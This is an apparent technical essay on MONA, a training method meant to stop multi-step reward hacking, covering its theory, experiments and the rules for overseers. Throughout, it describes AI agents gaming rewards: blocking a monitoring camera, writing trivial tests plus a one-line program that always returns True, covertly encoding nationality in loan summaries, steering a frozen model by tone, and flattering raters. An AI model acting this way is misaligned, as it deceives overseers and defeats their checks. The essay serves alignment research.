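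**If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state.** An action's score is then the expected return from taking that action once and letting the expert finish. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the action with the highest score is at least as good. If the agent also chooses the next action this way, instead of handing over to the expert, the expected return again cannot fall, and the same holds for each later action until the episode ends. This is one round of what textbooks call policy improvement.

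The two kinds of approval can lead to different choices. In an invented example, an agent repairing a faulty program can start by patching the symptom, reading the error log or rewriting the whole module.

| First step | Instantaneous reward | Expert's later reward | Score with expert's values | Best possible later reward | Score with optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
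| Read the error log | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the module | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Suppose the expert usually patches the symptom out of habit, for a return of 0.6. An agent that imitates the expert does the same. A myopic agent without approval also patches the symptom, because that gives the highest instantaneous reward, 0.5. With MONA and the expert's values, the agent reads the log and can expect a return of at least 0.8. It does not choose the rewrite, because the expert is not good enough at rewriting to get a higher return that way. The agent chooses the rewrite, which is the best option with a return of 1.1, only when MONA uses the optimal values.

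A developer could measure how well the new agent does from each state, use those values as the next approval, and repeat. But this is a standard way of doing ordinary RL, and would eventually lead to the policy with the highest observed return, even if that policy relies on reward hacks.

Both theorems assume that training finds the best action in every state and that the approval is exact for every action. The second assumption is demanding because the overseer in the example has to know how well the expert would finish a rewrite that the expert would never start, and being an expert at the task does not guarantee this knowledge.

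The theorems also measure success by the observed reward. In Camera Dropbox, the first theorem's ideal approval would teach the agent to block the camera. The DeepMind team avoided this by basing the approval on the ground-truth score. The first theorem therefore shows that approval can contain enough information for the agent to earn the highest possible observed reward, but it does not establish whether the resulting behavior is safe.

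### How errors add up

Real approval contains errors. If every estimate of the next state's value is off by at most α, the agent may overrate its chosen action by α and underrate the best one by α, so it can lose up to 2α at each step. In a 50-step task without discounting, an error of 0.05 could reduce the total reward by as much as 5.

Discounting limits the sum, and *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives the maximum loss as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error, which is 18 times the error for γ = 0.9 and 198 times for γ = 0.99. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, had earlier derived a similar limit, slightly tighter than one Bertsekas published in 1987. These limits guarantee that small errors cannot make performance arbitrarily bad, but they describe the worst case and are probably much higher than typical losses. They also apply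 only to loss measured by the reward that defines the values, so they do not protect against a faulty reward.

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their size. Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten states in a row, in which they halved the discount factor and took the guess h from the value function of either a policy that moved at random or a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones, and an agent guided by them learned the optimal policy. The short-sighted policy's values misled the agent. By analogy, an overseer who is poor at a task might still give useful approval if they can tell which situations are more promising.

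Cheng and colleagues also find that cautious guesses tend to be safer than optimistic ones. Rating a state too low does little harm unless the best route goes through it, while rating it too high can draw the agent to it. This suggests that MONA overseers should give low approval to steps they do not understand. Doing so would discourage some good but unfamiliar strategies, which MONA already makes hard to learn.

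### Noisy approval and no approval

Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of errors in approval in Camera Dropbox, using the tabular version of the algorithm. They added Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation ε to the ideal approval. In one comparison, ε was 0.9. The ideal approval for a good move and a wrong turn can differ by as little as 0.02, so noise of this size can easily hide which is better.

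With an optimization horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was better. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made reward hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance with no reward hacking. The pattern was similar on larger grids.

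This is encouraging, but finding the right horizon required the ground-truth score. A developer with only the observed reward would probably see it rise as the horizon grew, and might mistake the start of reward hacking for better performance. The noise was also random, with no bias toward the hack, so these runs do not test an overseer who consistently thinks a box looks good in front of the camera.

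In another set of runs, Farquhar and colleagues set the approval to zero everywhere. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). They see this as support for their view that myopic optimization prevents multi-step reward hacking and approval makes the agent competent. Very noisy approval may lead to more hacking than no approval because large random bonuses draw the agent into positions it would otherwise have no reason to visit, and it may be able to reach the hack from some of them.

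### Approval from learned classifiers

In March 2026, Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples, each consisting of a time, a state and an action. One classifier predicted the probability of the intended behavior, and the other predicted the probability of reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

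Heath varied the number of training examples, the length of the PPO training, the optimization horizon and the calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often the predicted behavior occurs. The best run used 512 examples, a horizon of one step and 1,536 PPO steps. Its agent never hacked the reward but showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with ideal approval. None of the runs with learned approval showed the strong reward hacking seen in ordinary RL, and most failed mainly because the agent could not do the task.

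The zero is hard to interpret because training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. At up to 50 steps per episode, that can be as few as 31 episodes. The hack requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that usually fails at the simple task would rarely manage the hack, whatever its incentives. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behavior.

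Heath also trained only one agent, with a single random seed, for most of the configurations. Results in reinforcement learning can vary considerably between seeds, and the best of many single runs may have scored best partly by luck. A repeat could therefore give a figure higher or lower than 11.9%, and training a few more agents might produce one that hacks.

To train the second classifier, Heath needed examples labeled as reward hacking, which many real overseers would not have. Such examples are easy to get in a small world where a program can recognize the hack, but MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer may not be able to recognize it.

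Heath thinks longer training could either produce the intended behavior or bring back the reward hacking. A clearer test would train several agents with learned approval for about a million steps, and train ordinary RL agents for the same number of steps at each stage. If the ordinary agents began to hack while the agents with learned approval completed the task honestly, the hacking rate of zero would be much better evidence of safety.

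## What the overseer may and may not use

Approval keeps an agent away from multi-step reward hacks only if the overseer bases it on the right information. Under Farquhar and colleagues' rule, the overseer may consider how good a step seems for the future, but not what happened after it. For example, an overseer who checks how the later code scored before rating the tests has broken the rule.

The reason is that information about the outcome carries the reward for a multi-step hack back to its first step. MONA's training program cuts the direct path by ending each score with its step, but approval based on results opens another one. In the invented triangle example, the approvals were 0.2 for trivial tests and 0.4 for thorough ones, and the code then earned 1.0 and 0.6. Suppose the overseer now lets the later reward count with a weight of w:

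approval = (1 − w) · judgment + w · later reward

The approval of the trivial tests minus the approval of the thorough tests is then 0.6w − 0.2. Training therefore favors thorough tests when w is below one third, and trivial tests again when w is above one third. At w = 1, the total scores are 1.9 for the trivial tests and 1.5 for the thorough tests, the same as in ordinary RL.

A little outcome dependence may therefore do no harm, but the safe amount depends on how much the hack raises the reward. If it raised the code's reward by 4 instead of 0.4, a weight of 5% would be enough to bring the hack back. A developer who doesn't know about the hack cannot calculate the safe amount, which is a good reason to keep the weight at zero.

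The overseer usually rates the steps after the agent has finished its episodes, when a full record of the code and its score already exists. So to follow the rule, the developer has to hide everything that came after the step being rated. A human rater who has seen all ten tests pass would probably think better of the tests, even while trying to ignore the result.

### Six ways to construct the approval

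Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect constructions that depend more on outcomes to be less safe but to produce higher observed reward, some of it perhaps from reward hacks. The table applies the six to the triangle task, again with invented numbers.

| Basis of the approval | What the overseer sees | Approval of trivial tests | Approval of thorough tests |
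|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The problem and the tests | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The overseer predicts how useful the tests will be if the agent continues | The problem and the tests | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A stronger predictor forecasts the code's reward | The forecast | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| The overseer writes the code in a simulator | The reward for the overseer's code | 1.0 | 0.9 |
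| The agent writes the code in a simulator | The reward for the agent's simulated code | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The agent writes the code for real | The actual reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Both sets of tests earn the same instantaneous reward, so training favors whichever has the higher approval.

In the safest construction, the overseer imagines taking over after the current step. A programmer reads the ten tests and judges whether they would help write the function. Ten tests that all use triangles with equal sides would catch few of the programmer's own mistakes, so they receive little reward. The agent can still write tests that only look useful, which is a single-step hack, but it gains nothing by preparing a plan that the programmer could not carry out. The construction is very restrictive, because excellent tests written with a tool that the programmer cannot use would also receive little reward.

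The overseer can instead assume that the agent will continue, and predict how useful the step will be without seeing what the agent does next. The programmer can then approve the tests written with the unfamiliar tool, as long as they can see why the tests would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out. They used this approach in their main experiments with language models.

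The agent can still mislead the overseer within a single step. The wording of the developer's question is also a risk, although this is an inference from the example. A programmer acting as overseer will mark trivial tests down if asked how much the tests will help in writing a correct function, but may mark them up if asked how well the agent's code will score, because they are easy to pass. The overseer would then reward the hack without having seen any outcome.

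A third option is to delegate the prediction to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on a result and the price reflects their combined estimate. The agent can then earn approval for good strategies that the overseer would not have understood. But traders who bet on the code's reward make money by predicting it correctly, whatever the reason for it. If they notice that easy tests lead to high scores, they will bid up the price, and the overseer will unknowingly reward the trick.

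The overseer can also finish the task in a simulator, or even in the real environment, and use the resulting reward. An honest programmer is very unlikely to write a one-line program that always returns True, so the original trick earns nothing extra. But honest code passes easy tests more often, which gives trivial tests a small advantage. The agent can also nudge the programmer into completing a hack. If all ten tests list the two equal sides first, a hurried programmer may write code that compares only the first two sides. The code passes every test, and the programmer never notices the missing comparisons.

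If the agent finishes the task in the simulator, it writes the one-line program and passes all the tests, so the trivial tests get full credit. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator rules out hacks that depend on what it leaves out. For example, if the real grading software counts a crash as a pass but the simulated version does not, the agent has no incentive to write tests that cause crashes. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but point out that a developer could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator.

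Finally, the overseer can wait until the agent finishes the real task, then calculate approval from the final reward, as ordinary RL would. This removes MONA's benefit, because the agent can again learn every multi-step hack that ordinary RL could teach.

The order is only approximate. In the table, the forecaster favors trivial tests by 0.3, while the programmer's trial run favors them by only 0.1. Using forecasts that were always right would be as dangerous as using the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues leave comparing the constructions in a realistic setting to future work. Heath, who tested approval from learned classifiers, lists both kinds of simulated outcome among the experiments still to do.

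### A test with a frozen model

The paper tests one way of basing approval on outcomes in the loan task, where the agent summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary alone. The reward favors decisions based on nationality. Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to covertly encode the nationality in the summary, but agents trained with MONA did not.

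In the standard MONA runs, a language model rated the text of each summary. For the test, Farquhar and colleagues instead gave each summary to a frozen model, which training does not change, and had it make the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Under this arrangement, the agent learned to steer the frozen model through the tone of the summaries, even though the agent's own later decision no longer affected the summary's score and a frozen model cannot learn a secret code. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the decisions. Nationality had no such effect when approval came from the language-model rater.

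Tone probably works because the frozen model only has to be more likely to reject an applicant whose summary sounds doubtful. It doesn't need the applicant's nationality, because the agent sees that when it writes the summary and can use a doubtful tone for applicants of particular nationalities.

Another analysis suggests that ordinary RL first finds the same trick. Farquhar and colleagues gave each agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and compared the reward for Gemini's decisions with the reward for the agent's own. They divided the difference by the agent's reward. A high figure means the agent gets much more out of its summaries than an outside reader does.

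For ordinary RL, the figure was low early in training, when the summaries steered the frozen model almost as well as they steered the agent. It later rose to roughly 50%, about the same as for MONA, as the agent became better at reading its own hidden signals. (The MONA agents reached this level by writing neutral summaries and learning to make good decisions from them.) Replacing the agent with a frozen model therefore prevents the two steps from developing a private code, but does not stop the agent from steering any reader that reacts to tone.

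The paper labels this inconsistently. It describes the ordinary RL agents' early strategy as a single-step hack, because it needs little coordination, but counts steering the frozen model as multi-step reward hacking. Whichever label is used, the summary gets approval because of a decision someone makes after reading it. A rater who judged only the summary would reward the biased tone only if they preferred it for its own sake.

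The experiment covers one two-step task, and its designers deliberately built the bias into the reward. If the reward had penalized decisions based on nationality, the same procedure would probably have taught the agent to write neutral summaries. Approval from a completed episode is only as reliable as the episode's final reward, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that reward.

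### The history and the next state

When scoring a step, the overseer may see everything that happened before it, including the results of earlier steps. In the restaurant example, the result of the wrong click affects only the score of the next step, which corrects the mistake. Going back to lower the score of the click itself might be fair, but it would break the rule.

Whether the overseer may see the immediate result of a step is less clear. A literal ban on observing consequences would rule this out, but Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, recommended it in the post's comments for agents that use a computer. The overseer would see the screen that appears after a click, which Shah thought was safe and would prevent many simple errors. The approval in Camera Dropbox already worked similarly, rating each move by the position it led to.

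Showing the overseer the next state does not reward the agent for anything it will do at a later step, because that state contains none of the agent's later actions. The agent could still choose an action that makes the next screen look good, such as closing a warning message, but that would be a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent in any case.

The next state reveals more of the outcome in some tasks than in others, though. After a click, the next state is one screen. After an email to a supplier, it may be the supplier's reply, and an overseer who sees a large discount may overlook a veiled threat in the email. After a command that starts a week-long program, it includes a week of results. Shah's recommendation therefore seems to suit small steps with routine results. For larger steps, such as the email, it would be safer for the overseer to rate the action before the result arrives.

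### Prediction markets

The published advice on prediction markets is contradictory. The January 2025 blog post lists them as an acceptable source of approval. So does the part of the paper that introduces approval, which also lists forecasting tournaments and entire research projects. But in their later discussion of the six constructions, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a market can reward a hack. In the loan task, for example, traders may notice the hidden nationality in a summary and predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent is doing something it shouldn't. The overseer then gives the summary high approval.

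A commenter on the blog post similarly objected that the traders might correctly guess that a strategy will work even if no one understands how. The reply conceded that with a prediction market it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

A market price satisfies the literal rule because traders set it before the outcome exists. But the rule is meant to ensure that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see, and a price alone doesn't show why a plan is valuable. The warning fits this purpose better than the earlier lists do, so developers should treat a market price without supporting reasons as unsafe approval.

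The same concern applies to a research team. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of ensuring that someone who knows more than you acts in your interest. A team could be safer than a market if it has to explain its forecast and the overseer approves only what the explanation supports. The overseer could also use a market price as a reason to look more closely at a strange step, without including the price in the score. These uses are inferences from the rule, and the paper does not test them.

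The wording of the bet would also matter. Traders betting on the code's reward would profit from spotting hacks. To pay them for spotting good work, the bet could be on how the function will perform in an outside team's tests, but someone would have to write and run those tests.

### Step scores computed from final results

Farquhar and colleagues rule out Math-Shepherd, AlphaMath and GLoRe, which score individual steps automatically, because the overseer's approval should not depend on observed consequences. Math-Shepherd takes a partly finished solution to a math problem, has a model complete it several times, and scores the latest step by whether or how often the completions reach the correct answer.

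Math-Shepherd resembles the frozen-model test, since a model finishes the task and the result determines the step's score. Scoring steps by their results is less of a concern in mathematics, where checking the final answer comes close to what the designers want. In the triangle task, the method would fail because completions that start from trivial tests would pass those tests nearly every time, so it would rate writing trivial tests as an excellent step.

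Later methods raise the same problem in other forms. AgentPRM's learned step values, for example, also reflect later rewards. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (October 2026) describes a way to train a model to predict, without seeing the finished interaction, what knowledge a task may require or which failures may occur. The same model acts as a teacher after it has seen information from the completed attempt, and training brings the early predictions closer to what the teacher would write. The method does not need a numerical score for the earlier output.

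This could be a good way to learn useful foresight when the final reward is reliable. If the reward is faulty, the teacher could pass on a hack. For example, if successful attempts at the triangle task all used easy tests, the teacher might favor the advice to keep tests simple. Using the teacher as a source of approval in MONA would therefore break the rule, even without telling the agent that easy tests earn 0.4 more.

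A developer can check a proposed approval by asking whether a step's score would change if later steps had gone differently. This check flags Math-Shepherd's scoring procedure and the frozen-model test, but not an overseer that learned from past outcomes and now scores new steps without seeing their results.

### Retraining the overseer on past outcomes

Human overseers learn from experience, and a developer would naturally want to retrain a reward model whose predictions turned out to be wrong. The experiments did not include an overseer retrained this way, so the effect on MONA has to be inferred from the paper's theorems.

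Suppose that after one round of training, the developer retrains the overseer on the rewards the agent's code received, and the overseer's approvals move halfway toward those rewards. Its approval of trivial tests rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its approval of thorough tests from 0.4 to 0.5, so the next round of training favors trivial tests. The overseer has not seen the outcome of any step it is rating, but the later reward still influences training on the first step through earlier episodes.

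If the developer keeps doing this, the approval approaches the rewards the current agent can expect after each step. Training then becomes the repeated policy improvement described earlier and can end with the same hacks as ordinary RL.

Retraining would at least be slower than ordinary RL, and the developer could inspect each new version of the overseer before using it. Someone might notice that the overseer's approval of trivial tests had tripled. But this safeguard relies on people detecting the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

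The danger depends mainly on which outcomes the overseer learns from. In the triangle task, retraining the overseer on the ground-truth score would teach it to rate trivial tests poorly, because functions written after them would do badly on tests the agent never saw. But someone has to be able to produce correct labels, as with Heath's classifiers.

The overseer could also learn from events the agent had no part in. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an event will happen, using only information available up to a cutoff date, and is rewarded once the outcome is known. One argument for this is that a judge model re-examining the same information can pass on its own biases, while the outcome adds new evidence. A forecaster trained this way on public events could probably give a MONA overseer better foresight without learning from the agent's past hacks. Training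 it on the agent's own episodes and their observed rewards would remove this protection.

Accurate predictions on past data are also weak evidence that an overseer is safe to train against. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) reports 75% accuracy at predicting users' next feedback from conversation records. It warns that this accuracy does not show that a developer can safely optimize new answers against the predictions, because the accuracy may shift when the answers change. Training constantly changes an agent's answers in whatever direction the predictor rewards.

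### The case for showing outcomes to the rater

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) makes a serious case for nearly the opposite rule, that raters should see the consequences of an AI's answer before they score it. If raters have to predict the consequences, the AI can earn a higher score by making them too optimistic. In one example, a shopping assistant tells a customer that two televisions have the 8K resolution the customer requires, when none of the available models do. The customer is pleased at first but later regrets the purchase.

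Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds a stage between the answer and the rating. A real or simulated user decides what to do based on the answer, a language model (called a *world model* in this role) simulates the result, and the rater then gives a score.

The theory behind RLHS compares two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. The *foresight value* is an average over the outcomes the user expects after talking to the AI, and the *hindsight value* is an average over the outcomes the world model predicts. The AI's answer can distort the user's beliefs, but it cannot distort the predictions if the developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong, but the AI has no incentive to make it wrong.

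Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the consequences. The error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N + 1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. It covers only the consequences that lie beyond the N steps, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulation.

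In the experiments, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B models gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant had access to eight features of each of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user's ratings and the outcomes. *Utility*, the ground-truth score, was −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature and 0 if the user chose nothing. A suitable option scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

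As the shopping assistant, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. When it was trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, so the method did not depend on a very accurate world model.

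Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of Llama-3-8B assistants. Each participant gave one rating right after the conversation and another after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
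| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so a developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have missed the difference. This is a problem for MONA because the overseer's approval is also a prediction that the agent can influence. Wang and colleagues describe research in which flattery increased during reinforcement learning from human feedback, as models learned to exploit the reward model's higher scores for agreement. They also report that larger models flatter more because these models are better at inferring what the user believes.

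The problem can also arise with AI judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that training with GRPO can amplify agreement-seeking if the judge's written criteria describe support or courtesy in terms of validation, deference or fewer corrections. The finding does not apply to all written criteria, but it is a warning for anyone who writes principles for a MONA overseer.

### Flattery or multi-step hacks

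In their paper, Farquhar and colleagues respond to RLHS by classifying flattery as a single-step hack and citing the frozen-model test as an example of what can go wrong with hindsight feedback. For future superhuman models, they consider it safer to keep basing ratings on foresight and reduce single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

Despite this disagreement, the loan test and the shopping experiments have similar setups. In both, the agent writes a text, someone else reads it and makes a decision, and the result determines how good the text was. They differ in what the result measured. In the shopping task, the result showed whether the product had the feature the customer needed, which is what the designers cared about. In the loan task, it was agreement with biased labels. Hindsight helped when the outcome was more trustworthy than the rater's prediction and did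 harm when the outcome measure was faulty.

The shopping assistants also had little opportunity to tamper with the outcome, because their work ended before the customer received the product. An agent that also handled returns and customer surveys could give bad advice, make returns difficult and send the survey only to satisfied customers. If raters saw the real results, they would see few returns and good reviews, and might reward the bad advice.

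The approaches therefore reduce different kinds of reward hacking:

| Training | Flattery and other ways to mislead the rater in one step | Multi-step reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| MONA with foresight ratings | Still rewarded if the rater believes it | No incentive from later rewards |
| Myopic training with simulated hindsight | Reduced if the simulated outcome reveals the deception | Can return if the outcome measure is faulty |
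| Ordinary RL on real outcomes | Reduced if the real outcome reveals the deception | Rewarded whenever it raises the return |

Some later work uses real user behavior instead of simulated consequences. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLUF, that trained a reward model to predict whether users would react positively. RLUF improved results in live use but also created pressure toward reward hacking. The paper's own method predicts several kinds of user behavior over different periods, so developers can see which behavior a hack exploits and change how the reward treats it. This is a form of patching, so someone still has to notice the hack.

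A developer could also use hindsight to check the overseer without training the agent on it. After rating the agent's steps, raters could see simulated consequences for a sample of them and report which ratings they would now change. Many large changes would suggest flattery. The consequences would not influence the agent as long as the original ratings stayed in place and nobody retrained the overseer on the results. This suggestion follows from the two arguments, but neither paper tested it.

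No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of feedback directly. To do so, researchers could train two copies of the same agent, one with foresight ratings and the other with hindsight ratings, on a task where it could both flatter the rater and prepare a hack several steps ahead. They would then measure each kind of hacking separately.

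## Which incentives the method removes and which remain

If the overseer follows these rules, one can prove which parts of an episode the agent has an incentive to influence. The proof uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains the agent's decisions, the quantities its objective adds up (*utility nodes*) and anything else that matters in the task.

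### A diagram with three steps

Suppose the triangle task had a third step, in which the agent writes a short user guide for its function. The diagram then has three actions (tests, code and guide), each followed by a state with the same number. Action 1 determines state 1, which is the problem plus the tests. State 1 and action 2 determine state 2, which adds the code. State 2 and action 3 determine state 3, which adds the guide. Each state has an arrow to the reward for its step. State 1 is the s′ of the earlier formulas.

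Under ordinary RL, all three rewards are utility nodes for the first action. Under MONA, the first action's only utility nodes are the reward for the tests and the approval of the tests, and both have an arrow from state 1. The rewards for the code and the guide remain in the diagram but are not part of the first action's objective.

This kind of analysis handles one decision at a time. To study the first action, we treat the agent's two later actions as fixed rules that respond to the state, like the rest of the environment.

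### When an agent has a control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a control incentive through a thought experiment. An agent already follows the best policy for its objective. Now let one variable, X, take the value it would have had after some other action d, and let this change affect the objective only through X. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the expected total changes:

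E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the sum of the utility nodes, and both averages take what the agent observed before acting as given.

In the invented scores for the triangle task, trivial tests earn 0.9 and the code then earns 1.0. If the guide earns 0.5 whatever the tests look like, the return is 2.4, the best available under ordinary RL. If we keep the trivial tests but give the code the 0.6 it would have earned after thorough tests, the return drops to 2.0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the code's reward.

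Under MONA, the agent's best choice is thorough tests, with a reward of 0.9 and an approval of 0.4, for a total of 1.3. Raising the code's reward from 0.6 to 1.0 doesn't change this total, so the agent has no control incentive on the code's reward. It does have one on the approval, because replacing the 0.4 with the 0.2 that trivial tests would have received lowers the total to 1.1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram can be enough to rule out an incentive, without any numbers. A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the objective, so the decision cannot change the total utility through X. They also show that for any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers creates the incentive.

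A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. Under ordinary RL, for example, the guide's reward lies on a path from the tests, but it is 0.5 either way, so the agent has no incentive to control it. MONA's safety argument relies on the absence of a path, which rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

### The theorem about MONA

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to compare ordinary RL with MONA. When an ordinary RL agent takes action i, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from i to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on state i, the instantaneous reward for step i, and the approval of step i.

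The proof for ordinary RL uses the path from the first action through states 1, 2 and 3 to the guide's reward. Each state also leads to its own reward, so every state and reward lies on a path to a utility node. The same holds from any action i onward, in an episode of any length.

For MONA, paths run from the first action through state 1 to the instantaneous reward and to the approval. Arrows still continue from state 1 to states 2 and 3, because the tests affect what happens later, but those paths end at rewards that are not part of the first action's objective.

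| What the choice of tests can influence | Control incentive under ordinary RL | Control incentive under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The tests, and the reward for them | Possible | Possible |
| The approval of the tests | Not part of the objective | Possible |
| The code, and the reward for it | Possible | None |
| The guide, and the reward for it | Possible | None |

If the approval of the tests depended on the code's score, there would be an arrow from state 2 to that approval, and the theorem would no longer apply.

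An example from Everitt and colleagues shows the same idea outside language models. A program recommends posts and earns a point for every click. The posts can change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the program may earn more clicks by changing those opinions. To remove this incentive, the designers can instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The program still gains by choosing posts the user would like, but gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a special case of MONA without an environment reward.

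The separate model must meet a condition similar to the one on MONA's approval. If it learned from the clicks of people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, its predictions would include the effect of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

The theorem doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so two agents with the same diagram may behave very differently. It also doesn't cover side effects. A MONA agent's tests can still make the code worse, although the agent gains nothing from that. Finally, the theorem applies only if the diagram matches the real training system. For example, if a logging tool lets raters see later scores and the designers didn't account for this, their diagram is missing an arrow.

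### The incentive to mislead the overseer

Under MONA, the agent can raise its approval by writing better tests or by making the tests look better than they are. The diagram cannot distinguish the two because both work through the same path. Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever provides the approval, for example by making a human rater expect good results from a bad action.

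MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence the overseer for the sake of later ratings. Under ordinary RL, an agent could gain by flattering a rater at step 3 to get more lenient ratings at step 10. Under MONA, training reinforces flattery at step 3 only if it raises the rating of step 3, even though it might also make the rater more lenient later.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good trade because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch and less harmful. They argue that multi-step hacks are harder to catch because long plans are difficult to judge, and that developers can limit the harm from a single-step hack by choosing small steps. They also argue that rewards for distant outcomes encourage an agent to seek things that help with almost any long task, such as money, access or protection from being switched off. They think a single-step hack is more likely to produce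 useless behavior.

The evidence on detection is mixed. In the coding task, some agents listed the expected answers in their code, which anyone reading it could notice. But customers rated Liang and colleagues' misleading shopping assistants about as highly as the more honest ones until the customers learned what they had bought. A single-step hack is hard to catch when the overseer lacks the information to check it, and having the agent plan over fewer steps doesn't give the overseer that information.

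The argument about harm holds only if developers measure the size of a step by its possible effects. One short command can delete a database or send money abroad, while 4,096 tokens of test code may be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and recommend keeping steps safely below the size that could do unacceptable damage. Small hacks can also add up, since an agent that exaggerates slightly in every answer may mislead many people.

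MONA also removes a check on proposals that sound good but don't work. Suppose a research agent proposes an impressive search that will find nothing. Ordinary RL would eventually penalize the proposal, if the final reward measured the result correctly. Under MONA, the proposal would keep its high approval. MONA therefore looks best when the overseer can judge individual steps well and the final reward is easy to corrupt.

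### Whether the incentives or the exploration prevent the hack

Training can keep an agent from learning a hack by steering its exploration away from the hack or by not reinforcing the hack when the agent tries it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA does both, but the theorem covers only reinforcement.

The Camera Dropbox agents that unlearned the hack under MONA had hacked in every episode at first, so a lack of exploration cannot explain why they stopped.

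The team plotted only the trial with the highest observed reward. Such selection is normally a reason for caution, but here it makes the result a little more convincing, because hacking raises the observed reward and a trial in which the agent kept hacking would have been more likely to be selected.

However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the short horizon from the effect of the approval. Under the ideal approval, each move toward the camera scored lower than the honest alternative, so training could correct the moves one at a time.

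An agent that has already learned a hack through ordinary RL would probably keep much of it under myopic optimization without approval, because moving a box toward the camera would score the same as any other ordinary move. Myopic optimization stops rewarding the preparation for a hack, but the approval has to make the agent give up preparation it has already learned. Developers who want to apply MONA to such a model would therefore need an overseer who rates the preparatory steps lower than honest ones, even without knowing what those steps are for.

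Farquhar and colleagues also report that an agent trained with MONA on the coding task learned to write good tests even after exposure to episodes with easy tests. This makes it less likely that the Camera Dropbox result depends on the small grid.

### Hacks that look good at every step

An agent with no incentive to prepare a hack may still prepare one by accident. Suppose the overseer in the triangle task likes short, readable tests and gives trivial tests an approval of 0.4 and thorough tests 0.3. Under MONA, the agent then learns to write trivial tests. It separately learns to write the one-line program at the next step, where that program earns the full 1.0. Together the two steps form the hack, though neither the agent nor the overseer planned it.

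Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that a short horizon excludes any particular class of hacks. Even the more basic idea that looking further ahead leads to higher returns turns out to be false in some cases. They give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The following rewards would produce these totals:

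| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

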